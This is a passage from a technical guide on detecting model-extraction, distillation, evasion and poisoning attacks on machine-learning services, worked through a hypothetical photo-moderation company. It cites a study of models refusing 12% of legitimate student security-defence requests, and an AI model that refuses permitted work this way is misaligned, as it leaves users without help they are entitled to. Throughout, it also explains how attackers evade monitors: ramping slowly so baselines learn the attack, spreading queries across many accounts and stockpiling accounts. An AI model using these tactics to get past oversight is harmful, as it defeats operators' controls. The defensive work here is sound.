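| The same, with a larger budget | 471,350 | 72.7% accuracy | Krishna and colleagues, 2019 (history) |
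| Distillation of one skill | 3,000 | 10.4 points gained in maths | Khilar, 2026 |
| Distillation of Claude by DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning data | Anthropic, February 2026 |
| Distillation of Claude by MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool-use data | Anthropic, February 2026 |
| Distillation of Claude by Alibaba | Over 151 million in May to July | Data for its Qwen models | Anthropic, September 2026 |
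| Evasion, labels only | 1,000 to 20,000 per image | Smaller alterations at larger budgets | Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019 (history) |
| Membership inference, scores returned | 1 per record | A guess about that record | Khaled and colleagues, 2022 (history) |
| Membership inference, labels only | About as many as label-only evasion, per record | A guess about that record | Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2021 (history) |

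The older extraction figures are probably too high for a careful attacker today. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025) describes attackers who use earlier answers to choose more informative queries, so they need fewer of them. Khaled and colleagues also found that attackers can copy adversarially trained classifiers with less than three-quarters of the queries needed for normally trained ones. If the photo company hardens its model against altered handbags, attackers may therefore need fewer queries to copy it.

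For a monitoring rule, the total number of prompts matters less than the number each account sends. CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026) reports 16,000 suspicious prompts from 4,000 users over two days in July 2026, an average of four each. The other rows below come from Anthropic's September figures.

| Campaign | Queries | Accounts | Average per account per day |
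|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, on its peak day | Nearly 3 million | Over 3,500 | About 860 |
| Xiaomi, over 20 days | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 | About 13 |
| Moonshot AI, over 10 days | Almost 300,000 | 5,380 | About 6 |
| The campaign against OpenAI, over 2 days | 16,000 | 4,000 | 2 |

Averages can hide a few very busy accounts. Even so, a rule that flags heavy users might have caught the first campaign but would almost certainly have missed the others, which spread their queries over many accounts. High per-account volume is a good sign of a lone or careless attacker, such as the handbag seller.

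### Baselines for accounts and customer types

The photo company should count each account's queries by the minute, hour, day and week, because a burst of 72 near-copies and a month of steady copying show up on different time scales. It also needs a baseline for each type of customer. A single shop that usually sends 5 photos a day is behaving abnormally if it sends 600, even though 600 is a small number on this service, where a marketplace might normally send 8,000 every weekday.

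For an established account, a reasonable baseline is the median count for the same weekday over the past eight weeks, since one backlog upload hardly moves a median. A new account has no history, so the company can blend its average with that of its type:

$$b = \frac{n\,\bar{x} + m\,g}{n + m}$$

Here $\bar{x}$ is the account's daily average over its first $n$ days, $g$ is the average for its type, and $m$ is the number of days of evidence that $g$ counts as. With $m = 7$, a three-day-old shop that averages 20 photos a day, of a type that averages 100, gets a baseline of 76.

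Some checks need no usage history. For example, a hobbyist's plan that runs at its limit from the first hour is odd regardless of any baseline. In a 2026 joint advisory on distillation by Chinese companies, the NSA, CISA and the FBI advise AI companies to compare usage with the subscription type, and to look for new accounts that go straight to maximum use and for throughput on the scale of a large enterprise.

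Launches and seasons change every customer's query volume at once. If the median shop sends 60% more photos in the last week of November, the company can multiply every shop's baseline by 1.6 for that week, so a shop that goes from 100 photos to 170 no longer looks unusual. Thresholds quickly become inaccurate if nobody updates them. Khilar tested detectors that look for unusual topics in real chat traffic. With thresholds set on early weeks, the detectors raised alarms in 12% of later attack-free weeks, instead of the intended 1%. Those detectors tracked topics rather than query volume, but volume also drifts over time.

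The company can't correct in this way for a sale at one shop or a marketplace moving its back catalogue, because other customers' query volumes don't rise at the same time. It can instead let customers announce a bulk upload and record an allowance, say 200,000 photos before Friday. The allowance needs a limit and an end date. Otherwise anyone who steals that customer's access key also gets a permanent exemption.

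### Why a simple Poisson threshold fails

The Poisson distribution is the usual first model for a count. It describes events that arrive independently at a constant average rate, and its variance equals its mean. An account that averages 100 photos a day would therefore have a standard deviation of 10 and about a 1.9 in a million chance of reaching 150 or more on a given day. Across 20,000 such accounts, a threshold of 150 should give about 0.04 false alarms a day, or roughly one a month.

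Real customers don't send photos independently at a constant rate. A shop photographs its new stock on Monday, uploads it all in an hour and then sends nothing until Thursday, and some shops are simply bigger than others. Suppose the counts follow a geometric distribution instead, which has the same mean of 100 but a standard deviation of about 100. The chance of reaching $n$ photos in a day is then

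$$P(X \ge n) = \left(\frac{100}{101}\right)^n$$

| Daily threshold | Innocent accounts flagged per day, Poisson | Innocent accounts flagged per day, geometric |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 0.04 | About 4,500 |
| 500 | Practically none | About 138 |
| 1,000 | Practically none | About 1 |

Both distributions belong to the negative binomial family, which has variance $\mu + \mu^2/r$ for a mean of $\mu$. It is geometric when $r = 1$ and approaches the Poisson as $r$ grows. The company can estimate $r$ for each customer type from its logs as $\mu^2/(s^2 - \mu)$, where $s^2$ is the observed variance. Shops whose counts have a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 50 have an $r$ of about 4. Real counts may have longer tails than any of these distributions, so a sensible last check is to apply the threshold to last quarter's log and count the customers it would have flagged.

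A separate baseline for each account removes most of the problem if the spread comes from steady accounts of different sizes, but not if it comes from accounts that vary from day to day, such as a shop that sends 10 photos one day and 400 the next.

A threshold of 1,000 photos a day catches the handbag seller on the first day of the burst. A more patient attacker could send 900 a day, never trigger it, and have 50,000 labels in 56 days. A longer window helps because daily swings partly cancel out. If an ordinary account's daily counts are geometric and independent, its 90-day total will be about 9,000, give or take 950, while the patient attacker's will be 81,000. However, the attacker would have the 50,000 labels well before the 90 days were over.

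### Slow excess and the CUSUM test

The cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, adds up small excesses from day to day, so the operator doesn't have to choose a window in advance. For a daily count $x_t$ and a baseline $\mu$, it keeps one running score per account:

$$S_t = \max(0,\ S_{t-1} + x_t - \mu - k), \qquad S_0 = 0$$

The company raises an alert when $S_t$ exceeds a limit $h$. The allowance $k$ keeps ordinary variation from accumulating and is usually half the increase the operator wants to detect. Because the score can't fall below zero, an account's quiet month doesn't offset a busy one later.

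For example, a steady account averages 100 queries a day, with a standard deviation of 20. The company wants to notice a lasting rise to 130, so it sets $k = 15$ and $h = 100$. From day 3, someone uses the account to copy the model.

| Day | Photos | Photos minus 115 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 104 | −11 | 0 |
| 2 | 92 | −23 | 0 |
| 3 | 131 | 16 | 16 |
| 4 | 127 | 12 | 28 |
| 5 | 135 | 20 | 48 |
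| 6 | 124 | 9 | 57 |
| 7 | 138 | 23 | 80 |
| 8 | 129 | 14 | 94 |
| 9 | 133 | 18 | 112 (alert) |

No daily count comes near 160, which is three standard deviations above the mean, yet the alert comes after only 217 extra photos. If daily counts are independent and normally distributed, a standard approximation gives one false alarm per account about every 9,000 days, or about two a day across 20,000 accounts.

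An attacker can evade detection for longer by staying well under the allowance. Five extra photos a day would go unnoticed for about 940 days on average, though at that rate one account would need 27 years to collect 50,000 labels. Fifteen a day would equal the allowance, and ordinary variation would set off an alert after about 38 days on average. The test is also much weaker for erratic customers. If the standard deviation is 100, the company has to multiply $k$ and $h$ by about five to keep the same false-alarm rate, and 25 extra photos a day would then go unnoticed for as long as five do on the steady account. CUSUM also needs a baseline from before the attack. It suits a stolen account or a previously honest customer who starts an attack, but an account opened for the attack has no innocent period, so the company can only compare it with others of its type.

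### When the baseline learns the attack

A baseline that updates itself can rise along with an attacker's traffic if the traffic grows slowly. Suppose the company raises an alert when an account's daily count exceeds 1.5 times its average for the previous 28 days. An attacker starts at 100 photos a day and sends 2% more each day. The daily count never exceeds the 28-day average by more than about 32%, so the account never triggers an alert. After 121 days it has sent about 50,000 photos and is sending more than 1,000 a day.

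Khilar tested the same tactic on topic detectors by gradually increasing a campaign over the eight weeks used to set their thresholds. Detection fell sharply for every detector, and almost to zero for two of them. Real campaigns also build up gradually. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* dates the earliest activity in its case to the first week of July, and CyberScoop reports a gradual rise until 24 and 25 July. Outsiders cannot tell whether the operators meant to mislead a baseline or were just adding accounts as they got them.

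The fix is to limit how fast a baseline can rise without a person's approval. If the photo company caps the increase at 10% a month and keeps the 1.5 multiplier, the same attacker triggers an alert on day 25, after about 3,300 photos. Growing customers will trigger alerts too, and someone has to review each one, but a sales team usually knows which customers are growing. The company should also leave days under investigation out of the baseline and compare the current baseline with an old copy, perhaps from six months earlier.

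### Timing

Two accounts that each send 100 photos can differ widely in their timing. The usual measure of how regular the intervals are is the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the gaps between queries divided by their mean. It is close to 0 for a program on a timer, about 1 for independent arrivals, and higher for people, who work in bursts separated by breaks. Activity in all 24 hours of the day suggests a program, or several people sharing one login.

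Both signs reveal automation, but when customers reach a service through their own software, nearly all of them automate their queries. A marketplace that checks a photo every five seconds all night is probably clearing a queue. The same pattern on a personal chat subscription is more suspicious, because the NSA, CISA and FBI describe companies buying such subscriptions in bulk and sharing them among teams of developers.

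Synchronised activity across accounts is harder to explain as ordinary use. In the DeepSeek campaign, Anthropic saw identical patterns and coordinated timing across accounts that also shared payment methods. It interpreted this as load balancing, in which one program spreads its work over many accounts. Timing relative to outside events can also help. When Anthropic released a new model during the MiniMax campaign, the operators redirected nearly half their traffic to it within 24 hours. Many legitimate customers also switch on release day, so the change is mainly useful for linking accounts already under suspicion.

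Accounts driven by one program don't always burst together. They may take turns, as Khilar (2026), in *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction*, shows using only the time each request arrived and the time its answer finished. Picture eight workers, each of which sends a request, waits for the full answer and then sends the next through another of forty access keys. Which keys are busy keeps changing, but the number busy at once stays close to eight. Khilar measures this with a ratio:

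$$R = \frac{\operatorname{Var}\left(\sum_i X_i\right)}{\sum_i \operatorname{Var}(X_i)}$$

$X_i$ is the number of requests in progress on key $i$. In the example, each key is busy a fifth of the time, so each $X_i$ has variance 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, and the forty variances add up to 6.4. With forty unrelated customers, the variance of the total would also be 6.4, and $R$ would be 1. With eight workers who never pause, the total is always 8, so its variance and $R$ are both 0. $R$ rises above 1 when keys are busy at the same times.

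The method works best once something else has exposed part of a campaign. Given a fifth of the campaign's keys, Khilar's statistics ranked the rest among as many as 3,069 real accounts within 20 minutes. The chance that a campaign key ranked above an unrelated one was between 92% and nearly 100%, depending on how the program chose its keys. Random delays of up to 30 seconds didn't hide a program that rotated through its keys. Giving each worker its own key did hide the campaign, but cut its throughput to 55–61% when quotas were tight and the attacker had few parallel workers.

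Searching without any known accounts failed on the real traffic. A company that spreads one queue of work over several of its keys has the same timing as a campaign, so timing can show that accounts share software, but not why they share it. The photo company would probably learn little from $R$, because its answers take 41 milliseconds and its keys are idle nearly all the time. The method suits language models, whose answers take seconds.

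### Measuring how much an account has learned

An attacker learns much less from 50,000 photos of one shoe than from 50,000 varied photos, but the query count is the same for both. Kesarwani, Mukhoty and colleagues (2017), in *Model Extraction Warning in MLaaS Paradigm*, proposed estimating how much an account could have learned about a model and warning the model's owner when the estimate passes a limit. They worked with decision trees, which sort an input through a series of questions until it reaches a "leaf" that gives the label.

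In their first method, the monitor plays the attacker. It trains its own tree, $T_u$, on the queries and answers of account $u$, then measures how well that tree sorts a set of labelled examples $S$ from the owner. The measure is information gain, the reduction in entropy (uncertainty about the label) once the tree has sorted the examples into leaves:

$$IG(S,T) = H(S) - \sum_{l} \frac{|S_l|}{|S|}\,H(S_l), \qquad \text{status}_u = 100 \times \frac{IG(S,T_u)}{IG(S,T_O)}$$

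Here $H$ is entropy, $S_l$ is the set of examples that land in leaf $l$, and $T_O$ is the owner's tree. Suppose half of the examples are "permitted" and half "banned", so their entropy is 1 bit. If the account's tree sorts them into two equal leaves that are each 90% pure, 0.47 bits of entropy remain and the gain is 0.53 bits. If the owner's tree separates them perfectly, its gain is 1 bit, and the account's extraction status is 53%.

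The second method needs less storage and computation because the monitor doesn't store queries or train anything. For each leaf of the decision tree, it records the smallest and largest value the account has sent for every input feature. These ranges define a box. The account's status is the average share of each class's volume that its boxes cover, weighted by how common the class is. An account that has covered half the volume of a class making up 70% of the data, and a quarter of the volume of the other class, has a status of 0.7 × 50% + 0.3 × 25% = 42.5%. Two queries in opposite corners of a leaf can make its box cover the whole leaf. This is reasonable for a decision tree because every input in a leaf gets the same label, but the reasoning doesn't apply to a neural network that labels photos, which has no leaves.

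Kesarwani and colleagues also measured the status of groups of accounts. Ten simulated attackers ran an extraction attack at once, and after 1,000 queries each, the status was 28% for one attacker, 51% for three together and 69% for five. There are about 27 billion billion possible groups of five among 20,000 accounts, too many to check, so the monitor builds a group greedily, adding whichever account raises the status most. The resulting group has the highest combined status the search could find, but its members may not be working together. On the photo service, they would probably be the five largest marketplaces.

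An attacker can also aim for low coverage. *A framework for the extraction of Deep Neural Networks* (2019) suggests that someone who knows about the monitor could pick less informative samples from a limited part of the input space. The handbag seller might do this unintentionally, because fooling the model about handbags only requires a copy that is accurate on inputs similar to handbags.

More recent methods compare whole windows of traffic with normal traffic, without estimating what any one account knows. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) uses the maximum mean discrepancy, which turns each query into a list of numbers and compares average similarities:

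$$\text{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}\,k(x,x') + \mathbb{E}\,k(y,y') - 2\,\mathbb{E}\,k(x,y)$$

Here $x$ and $x'$ are queries from the window, $y$ and $y'$ are normal queries, and $k$ measures similarity. For a suitable $k$, the result is zero if the two kinds of traffic have the same distribution. Across fourteen pairings of attack and normal traffic, the detector flagged every window that held only attack queries and 0.3% of normal windows. On real chat traffic that changed from week to week, Khilar measured a false alarm rate of 11.6% for this kind of test, with the threshold set for 1%.

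Khilar's own detector looks for groups of accounts whose queries are unusual when considered together. In held-out weeks of traffic, it caught simple campaigns 86–100% of the time, with about 2% false alarms. Campaigns that escaped every detector improved the attacker's model by at most 42% as much as an easily detected one did. But honest customers who ran a standard maths test through 3 or 10 accounts triggered Khilar's detector in about 80% of weeks, as often as real distillation did. Attackers made up at least 14% of the accounts in the successful tests. Khilar found no practical detector when attackers made up 2.5% of accounts or less, and fifty attackers among the photo company's 20,000 accounts would be 0.25%.

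## Counts of predicted class labels

A class-label count is the number of times the model returned a given label, for one account or for the whole service. The counts for all the labels form a histogram of the model's answers, which query volume doesn't record. The photo company's model normally labels 98% of photos "permitted" and the other 2% as one of nine kinds of banned goods, so a few dozen extra prohibited labels on one account are easy to see.

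### One label on one account

Suppose an account has sent 400 photos, about four days' traffic for an ordinary customer, and 60 of them received a prohibited label. If every photo has the same chance $p$ of such a label, independently of the others, the number of prohibited labels $X$ among $n$ photos follows the binomial distribution:

$$P(X \ge k) = \sum_{i=k}^{n} \binom{n}{i} p^i (1-p)^{n-i}, \qquad \text{mean} = np, \qquad \text{s.d.} = \sqrt{np(1-p)}$$

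With $n = 400$ and $p = 0.02$, the company expects 8 prohibited labels, with a standard deviation of 2.8. Sixty is more than 18 standard deviations above that, and the chance of reaching it is about 2 in $10^{33}$. The company could set its limit far lower. At 22 prohibited labels per 400 photos, it would flag about one innocent account, on average, for every two checks of all 20,000 accounts.

The account could instead belong to a marketplace's own moderation team, which checks listings that shoppers have reported, so many of its photos really do show banned goods. If 15% do, 400 photos produce 60 prohibited labels, the same count as the attacker's. The tiny probability rules out only an ordinary customer reaching that count in a week by chance, so the company can't use it to tell an attacker from a moderation team.

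Accounts differ like this all over the service. A kitchen shop keeps getting "weapon" for its knives, and an online pharmacy gets "medicines". If $\rho$ is the correlation between two photos from the same account, the variance of the count becomes

$$np(1-p)\,[1 + (n-1)\rho]$$

Even a $\rho$ of 0.05 raises the standard deviation from 2.8 to 12.8. If the accounts' own rates follow a beta distribution (the usual choice for rates that vary), about 1% of honest accounts, or some 200 customers, would have 60 or more prohibited labels. As with query volume, the company should compare each account with its own past and with others of its type. A shop that jumps from 2% to 15% in a week is worth checking, but a moderation desk that has been at 15% for a year probably isn't. Giving moderation teams a separate access key keeps their photos out of the shop's baseline.

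### The whole histogram

Two accounts with the same number of prohibited labels can have very different histograms. Someone copying the whole model needs examples of every label, but only about 111 of 50,000 ordinary photos would get each prohibited label. An impatient attacker therefore collects photos of prohibited items, such as weapons and medicines, and spreads the queries over labels that normal users rarely trigger. Someone trying to get one fake handbag past the model repeatedly gets the label "counterfeit".

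The chi-squared test compares all the labels at once. For each label $j$ it takes the observed count $O_j$ and the expected count $E_j$:

$$X^2 = \sum_{j} \frac{(O_j - E_j)^2}{E_j}$$

With ten labels, the test has nine degrees of freedom, and $X^2$ exceeds 27.9 by chance about once in a thousand tests. The table shows four accounts that have each sent 4,500 photos, assuming the nine prohibited labels are equally common.

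| Account | "Permitted" | "Counterfeit" | Each of the other eight | $X^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical customer | 4,410 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Extraction | 4,050 | 50 | 50 | 1,469 |
| Evasion | 4,050 | 450 | 0 | 19,469 |
| Honest handbag reseller | 4,410 | 90 | 0 | 720 |

The extraction and evasion accounts have 450 prohibited labels each, so the binomial test can't distinguish them. The reseller's total is normal, and only the chi-squared test wrongly flags it. An analyst can find which label caused a chi-squared flag by computing $(O_j - E_j)/\sqrt{E_j}$ for each label.

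The test becomes unreliable when expected counts are small, and a common rule is that each label should have an expected count of at least 5. On the photo service, meeting this rule takes 2,250 photos. For accounts with fewer photos, the company can merge the rarer labels or go back to the binomial test.

False alarms like the reseller's are common enough that researchers now include them in their tests. *D-ADD* (2025), which proposes a defence against model stealing, includes honest users who send images from only some of the model's classes. Label counts can also miss an attack when an extraction client's histogram is normal. An attacker who sends 50,000 ordinary marketplace photos matches the baseline for every label, but learns little about the rare classes.

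A histogram of how hard queries are for the model may catch some of these attackers. *HODA* (Sadeghzadeh, Sobhanian and colleagues, 2021) measured difficulty by saving copies of the model from different stages of its training and recording the stage at which each photo's label stopped changing. The labels of normal photos mostly settled early. Attackers without access to data like the model's own sent photos whose labels settled late, and 100 queries were enough to detect them with a high success rate. An attacker with ordinary marketplace photos would presumably pass this test too.

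The coverage-based extraction status that Kesarwani and colleagues proposed gives common classes more weight. On the photo service, an account that had covered all of the nine prohibited labels but none of "permitted" would get a status of 2%. The company would do better to look at the rare labels separately.

### What a flagged query costs an attacker

Most research on evasion counts an attacker's queries as if they all cost the same. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, argue that they don't. They call a query flagged if the model gives it a label that the operator wants to keep out. An unflagged photo costs its sender almost nothing, while a flagged one can bring throttling, a suspended account or a blocked network address. They write the attacker's cost as

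$$\text{cost} = Q_{\text{total}} \cdot c_0 + Q_{\text{flagged}} \cdot c_{\text{flagged}}$$

where $Q_{\text{total}}$ includes the flagged queries, $c_0$ is the basic cost of any query and $c_{\text{flagged}}$ is the much larger extra cost of a flagged one.

They then counted the flagged queries in existing attacks that use only predicted labels. The target was a common image classifier, and the photo's original label stood in for the prohibited one. Each row gives the median number of queries needed to reach an alteration of a set size. The first four attacks limit the total change to the image, and the last two limit the change to any one pixel.

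| Attack | Share flagged | Flagged queries | All queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT | 51% | 4,975 | 9,731 |
| Boundary | 84% | 3,843 | 4,555 |
| Sign-OPT | 53% | 1,528 | 2,873 |
| HopSkipJump | 54% | 953 | 1,752 |
| HopSkipJump, per-pixel limit | 50% | 1,789 | 3,591 |
| RayS, per-pixel limit | 74% | 244 | 328 |

The shares are high because a search for the point where the label flips puts many of its test images on the wrong side. A search like this could easily produce the 60 prohibited labels in the earlier photo service example. If 108 of the 400 photos came from the search and half of those were flagged, they would contribute 54 prohibited labels, and the other 292 photos would add about 6 at the normal rate.

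Debenedetti and colleagues also ran RayS against a commercial detector of sexual images, where it needed 225 queries, 172 of them flagged. To estimate the burden on an attacker, they used Meta's published rules, which block an account from posting for a day after seven violations. An attacker who used each account for seven flagged images would need about 25 accounts. Since Meta also let users upload 1,000 photos to one album, they guess that a flagged query is 1,000 to 10,000 times as burdensome to an attacker as an unflagged one. Attackers can reduce the number of flagged queries, usually by sending more queries in total, so a low count doesn't rule out an attack.

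The photo company can't copy Meta's rule unchanged, because its customers pay it to find banned goods. An ordinary account gets two prohibited labels a day, so it would reach seven violations by the fourth day. The commercial detector was in the same position and charged the same for every query. The marketplace that uses the service could apply such a rule more easily, because it knows which seller uploaded each photo and few honest sellers upload seven banned items. If the marketplace sends an anonymous seller number with each photo, the photo company can count labels per seller as well as per account.

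A falling count can also be hard to interpret. If an account that has received 200 "counterfeit" labels suddenly stops getting them, the seller may have given up or may have found a version of the photo that gets past the classifier.

### The whole service and innocent drift

Adding up the labels from every account gives a much steadier histogram, but it makes the tests above too sensitive. In a day's 2 million photos, the company expects 40,000 prohibited labels, with a standard deviation of 198. A day with 41,000 is five standard deviations above the expected count, but the rate has only risen from 2% to 2.05%, which is too small a change to be worth investigating.

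A divergence measures the size of a change without growing with the number of photos. The usual one is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the current shares $q_j$ and the baseline shares $p_j$:

$$D(q \,\|\, p) = \sum_j q_j \ln\frac{q_j}{p_j}$$

$D$ is zero when the two histograms match. With all nine prohibited labels counted as one, a rise to 2.05% gives a $D$ of 0.000006, while a rise to 4% gives 0.008, more than a thousand times as much. For small changes $X^2$ is about $2nD$, so a large $n$ makes even a trivial difference significant. The company can calculate $D$ for each week of the past year and set its threshold above the largest value that had an innocent cause. Before calculating $D$, it should add a small constant to every count, because a label missing from the baseline would make $D$ infinite.

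The divergence $D$ also determines how quickly a monitor can notice a change. Khilar uses a result from the 1940s that the best possible sequential test with false-alarm probability $\alpha$ needs about $\ln(1/\alpha)/D$ queries on average. If 15% of an account's labels are prohibited instead of 2%, $D$ is 0.18, and with an $\alpha$ of 1 in 20,000 the test needs about 55 photos. If 3% are prohibited, it needs about 4,500 photos, or six weeks of ordinary traffic.

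Most changes in label counts across a whole service have innocent causes. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, give the example of a model that looks for pneumonia in chest X-rays. It finds the disease in about 0.1% of patients from August onwards, but in 5% during one week in January. The rate rises because more people have pneumonia, not because the model has changed or is under attack.

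Under certain conditions, the real mix of classes provably changes if and only if the mix of predicted labels does, so an operator can detect the change without knowing any true labels. The main condition is that each class still looks the same as before, just as pneumonia looks the same on an X-ray in January as in August. Evasion breaks this condition because the attacker changes how members of a class, such as counterfeit handbags, look to the model.

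The photo company can use this to tell the two apart. Suppose its model finds 90% of banned goods and wrongly flags 0.5% of permitted ones. If the share of prohibited labels rises from 2% to 4% before Christmas, the real share of banned goods must have risen from about 1.7% to 3.9%. The model will miss more of them, and people who recheck a random sample of "permitted" photos should find about 41 banned items in every 10,000, up from 17. If they find 100 in every 10,000, a busier season can't explain the increase. Either someone is evading the model or there is a new kind of product it can't recognise.

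The company can first run two checks that take less work. One is to recalculate the histogram without the fifty accounts that have the most prohibited labels. If the change disappears, it came from those accounts, whereas seasonal drift usually affects many customers at once. The other is to run last week's model and this week's on the same photos, so that any difference in the labels must come from the retraining.

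For slow changes, *Sequential changepoint detection in classification data under label shift* (2020) recommends testing the classifier's predictions continuously instead of in batches. A simple version works like the CUSUM score for query volume. To detect a rise in the share of "prohibited" labels from 2% to 4%, the company adds 0.69 to the score for each "prohibited" label, subtracts 0.02 for each "permitted" one, and never lets the score fall below zero.

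The service-wide histogram is poor at detecting attacks spread over many accounts. If 200 accounts each get four prohibited labels a day instead of two, the daily total rises by 400 from its usual 40,000. That increase is only two standard deviations under a binomial model, and real traffic varies more than the model predicts.

### Labels that users send back

The labels customers submit as corrections need a separate histogram, because a poisoning campaign changes their counts before the retrained model can do harm.

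In *Attacks against machine learning*, Google's Elie Bursztein (2018) described campaigns of this kind against Gmail. Between the end of November 2017 and early 2018, spammers made at least four large attempts to shift the spam filter by reporting huge numbers of spam messages as "not spam". The precursor was a surge in "not spam" labels, and the harm would have been a filter that let similar spam through to everyone. Bursztein describes these only as attempts and gives no figure for any spam that got through as a result.

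Harmful changes can be much smaller than the surges against Gmail. In 2008, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues at Berkeley made another spam filter, SpamBayes, useless by controlling 1% of its training messages. The same share might not do as much damage to an image classifier, but the result is a good reason not to rely on totals. Suppose the photo company receives 10,000 corrections a week, and 40 of them normally change "weapon" to "permitted". Fifty new accounts then make two such corrections each. Two corrections from one account look harmless, and the weekly total rises by only 1%. But the count for that particular change rises from 40 to 140, about 16 standard deviations above normal if such corrections arrive independently. The company should therefore count corrections separately for each of the 90 pairs of old and new labels.

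The surge might also be legitimate. If last week's retraining made the model worse at recognising bread knives, customers would correct it in the same way, so the company needs a person to look at the photos.

Bursztein recommends three precautions. The first is to limit how many training examples one user or network address can contribute, or to give each further report less weight. The second is to compare the new classifier with the old one on the same traffic before launch. The third is to keep a "golden dataset", a fixed set of attacks and normal content that every new version must label correctly before it is launched. The photo company's set would include many photos of knives, so a model that labelled them "permitted" would be rejected.

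Attackers also push labels the other way. Bursztein describes users of the forum 4chan who left thousands of one-star ratings for CNN's app in 2017, and warns that people use feedback to attack competitors. On the photo service, a rival could submit corrections that label a shop's genuine handbags "counterfeit". Whoever gains from the false labels did not necessarily send them, because attackers sometimes boost innocent people's content to hide their own involvement.

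### Refusals, filter hits and topics on language models

A language model produces free text rather than fixed labels, so the operator can instead count how often the model refuses an account's requests, how often a safety filter (a separate program that checks prompts or answers) blocks them, and what topics they cover. A refusal is the closest equivalent to a flagged query, since someone trying to jailbreak a model tends to get repeated refusals until one version of the prompt works.

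Several companies already offer such counts. Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service has a dashboard that shows customers their blocked requests by category (hate, sexual content, self-harm and violence). For each user, it lists the number and share of abusive requests in each category and an overall abuse score from 0 to 1. Microsoft advises combining these figures with other signals before suspending a user.

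The simplest rules have very low thresholds. Elastic's *AWS Bedrock Guardrails Detected Multiple Violations by a Single User* (2024), a ready-made rule for Amazon's language model service, raises an alert when one user has more than one violation. According to Elastic, the rule runs every ten minutes and searches the past hour. If a filter wrongly blocks 1% of harmless prompts, a user who sends 100 of them in an hour has a 26% chance of triggering the rule. Elastic lists overly strict policies and honest misunderstandings as causes of false alarms. Applying a binomial test to the share of each user's prompts that are blocked would treat heavy users more fairly.

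Operators also have to decide whose requests to count together. A company that builds a chatbot on someone else's model may send the prompts of 50,000 people through one account, and three hits from one person mean something different from three hits spread over all of them. OpenAI asks such companies to attach a stable, anonymous identifier for each end user. It sorts requests to GPT-5 by risk and warns an organisation whose requests repeatedly reach high levels. If the requests continue, usually for more than seven days, OpenAI cuts off the organisation's access to the model. When the company supplies identifiers, OpenAI can block one person without blocking the others.

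Refusals are harder to count than labels because they come in different forms. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) asked models to repeat texts and treated any failure as a refusal. Some refusals came back as error codes and others as ordinary sentences. In the first run with GPT-4.1, text length was the explanation for 103 of the 166 refusals. A raw count would mostly have reflected long documents, so the log needs a field for the reason for each refusal.

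Even a correct count flags some people who are not attackers. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,390 conversations from a competition in which students defend computer systems against professional attackers. Every request was legitimate, yet the models refused 12.2% of them. They refused 43.8% of requests about making a system harder to attack and 34.3% about analysing malware, but none about reading logs. They refused more often when students explained that they were authorised (21.8%) than when they did not (11.6%). Like the moderation team, these students have a count that looks like an attacker's because of the work they do.

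The models in that study were several generations old, but their refusal rates differed enough to show why each model version needs its own baseline. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5% of the requests and Llama 3.3 refused 6.6%, so an operator that switches models could see refusals triple overnight for every security customer. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* page, which covers its 2026 models, still says that the company may occasionally flag legitimate security work and that customers can appeal.

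Appeals give a rough idea of how often account-level decisions are wrong. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) records 11.4 million banned accounts from January to June 2026 and 398,000 appeals, of which 42,000, or about one in nine, succeeded. That fraction isn't a false-alarm rate, because the bans have many causes and most people never appealed.

Refusals and filter hits do little to reveal distillation, because someone copying a model's skill at maths asks nothing that it would refuse, so the operator has to count topics instead. The trade site AI News, reporting on the campaigns against Claude, lists heavy volume in a few areas and repetitive prompts among the hallmarks of distillation. One prompt asked the model to act as an expert data analyst, which is harmless on its own but suspicious when variations of it arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts.

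Topic counts for single accounts rarely catch these campaigns, since honest users also have favourite topics. When Khilar spread each campaign over 50 accounts of typical volume, tests of individual accounts caught it in at most 1% of weeks. Khilar's detector for unusual groups did much better when the campaign had a narrow subject, catching 93% of the maths campaigns and 62% of the coding ones. It caught only 1% of the campaigns built on a broad mixture of instructions.

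## Account creation and groups of linked accounts

An attacker who expects a service to limit or ban heavy users needs spare accounts before starting a large extraction, so opening accounts is the typical precursor. The operator can usually see this step because accounts must be opened on the service itself or through a company that resells it, whereas an attacker can train a substitute model on their own hardware.

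### Splitting the work

If an attacker wants $Q$ queries a day and each account can safely send $L$, the number of accounts needed is

$$A = \lceil Q/L \rceil$$

Suppose the photo company reviews any account that sends more than 500 photos a day. An attacker who wants 100,000 labels a day needs 200 accounts, and this per-account threshold will flag none of them.

The attacker's 200 accounts might still be noticeable as a group. If honest customers' daily counts follow a geometric distribution with a mean of 100, about 90 of the company's 20,000 accounts send between 450 and 500 photos on a given day. The attacker's accounts, all running at the limit, raise that number to about 290. A more careful attacker would send 100 photos from each of 1,000 accounts. Each account would look like an average customer's, and only the number of new accounts and the things they have in common would be unusual.

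Bans force the attacker to buy replacement accounts. If an account costs $c$ to set up and survives for $n$ queries, it adds $c/n$ to the cost of each query. At $2 an account, collecting 50,000 labels takes $20 worth of accounts if the company bans each one after 5,000 queries, and $200 worth if it bans them after 500, which is still cheap for a copy of the model.

Attackers can also hide the sign-ups by opening accounts gradually, well before the attack. If the company normally gains 40 accounts a day, opening 200 in one afternoon would raise that day's count to 240, but opening 4 a day for 50 days raises the daily count only to 44, well within normal variation. The stockpile becomes visible when the attacker starts using it. If about 3 long-idle accounts send their first photo on an ordinary day and 203 do so one Monday, the extra accounts were probably stockpiled. By then the attack has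 begun, so the company has lost most of the warning that a precursor should give.

### What to record at sign-up and afterwards

| Record | What it can reveal | Innocent reason for a match |
|---|---|---|
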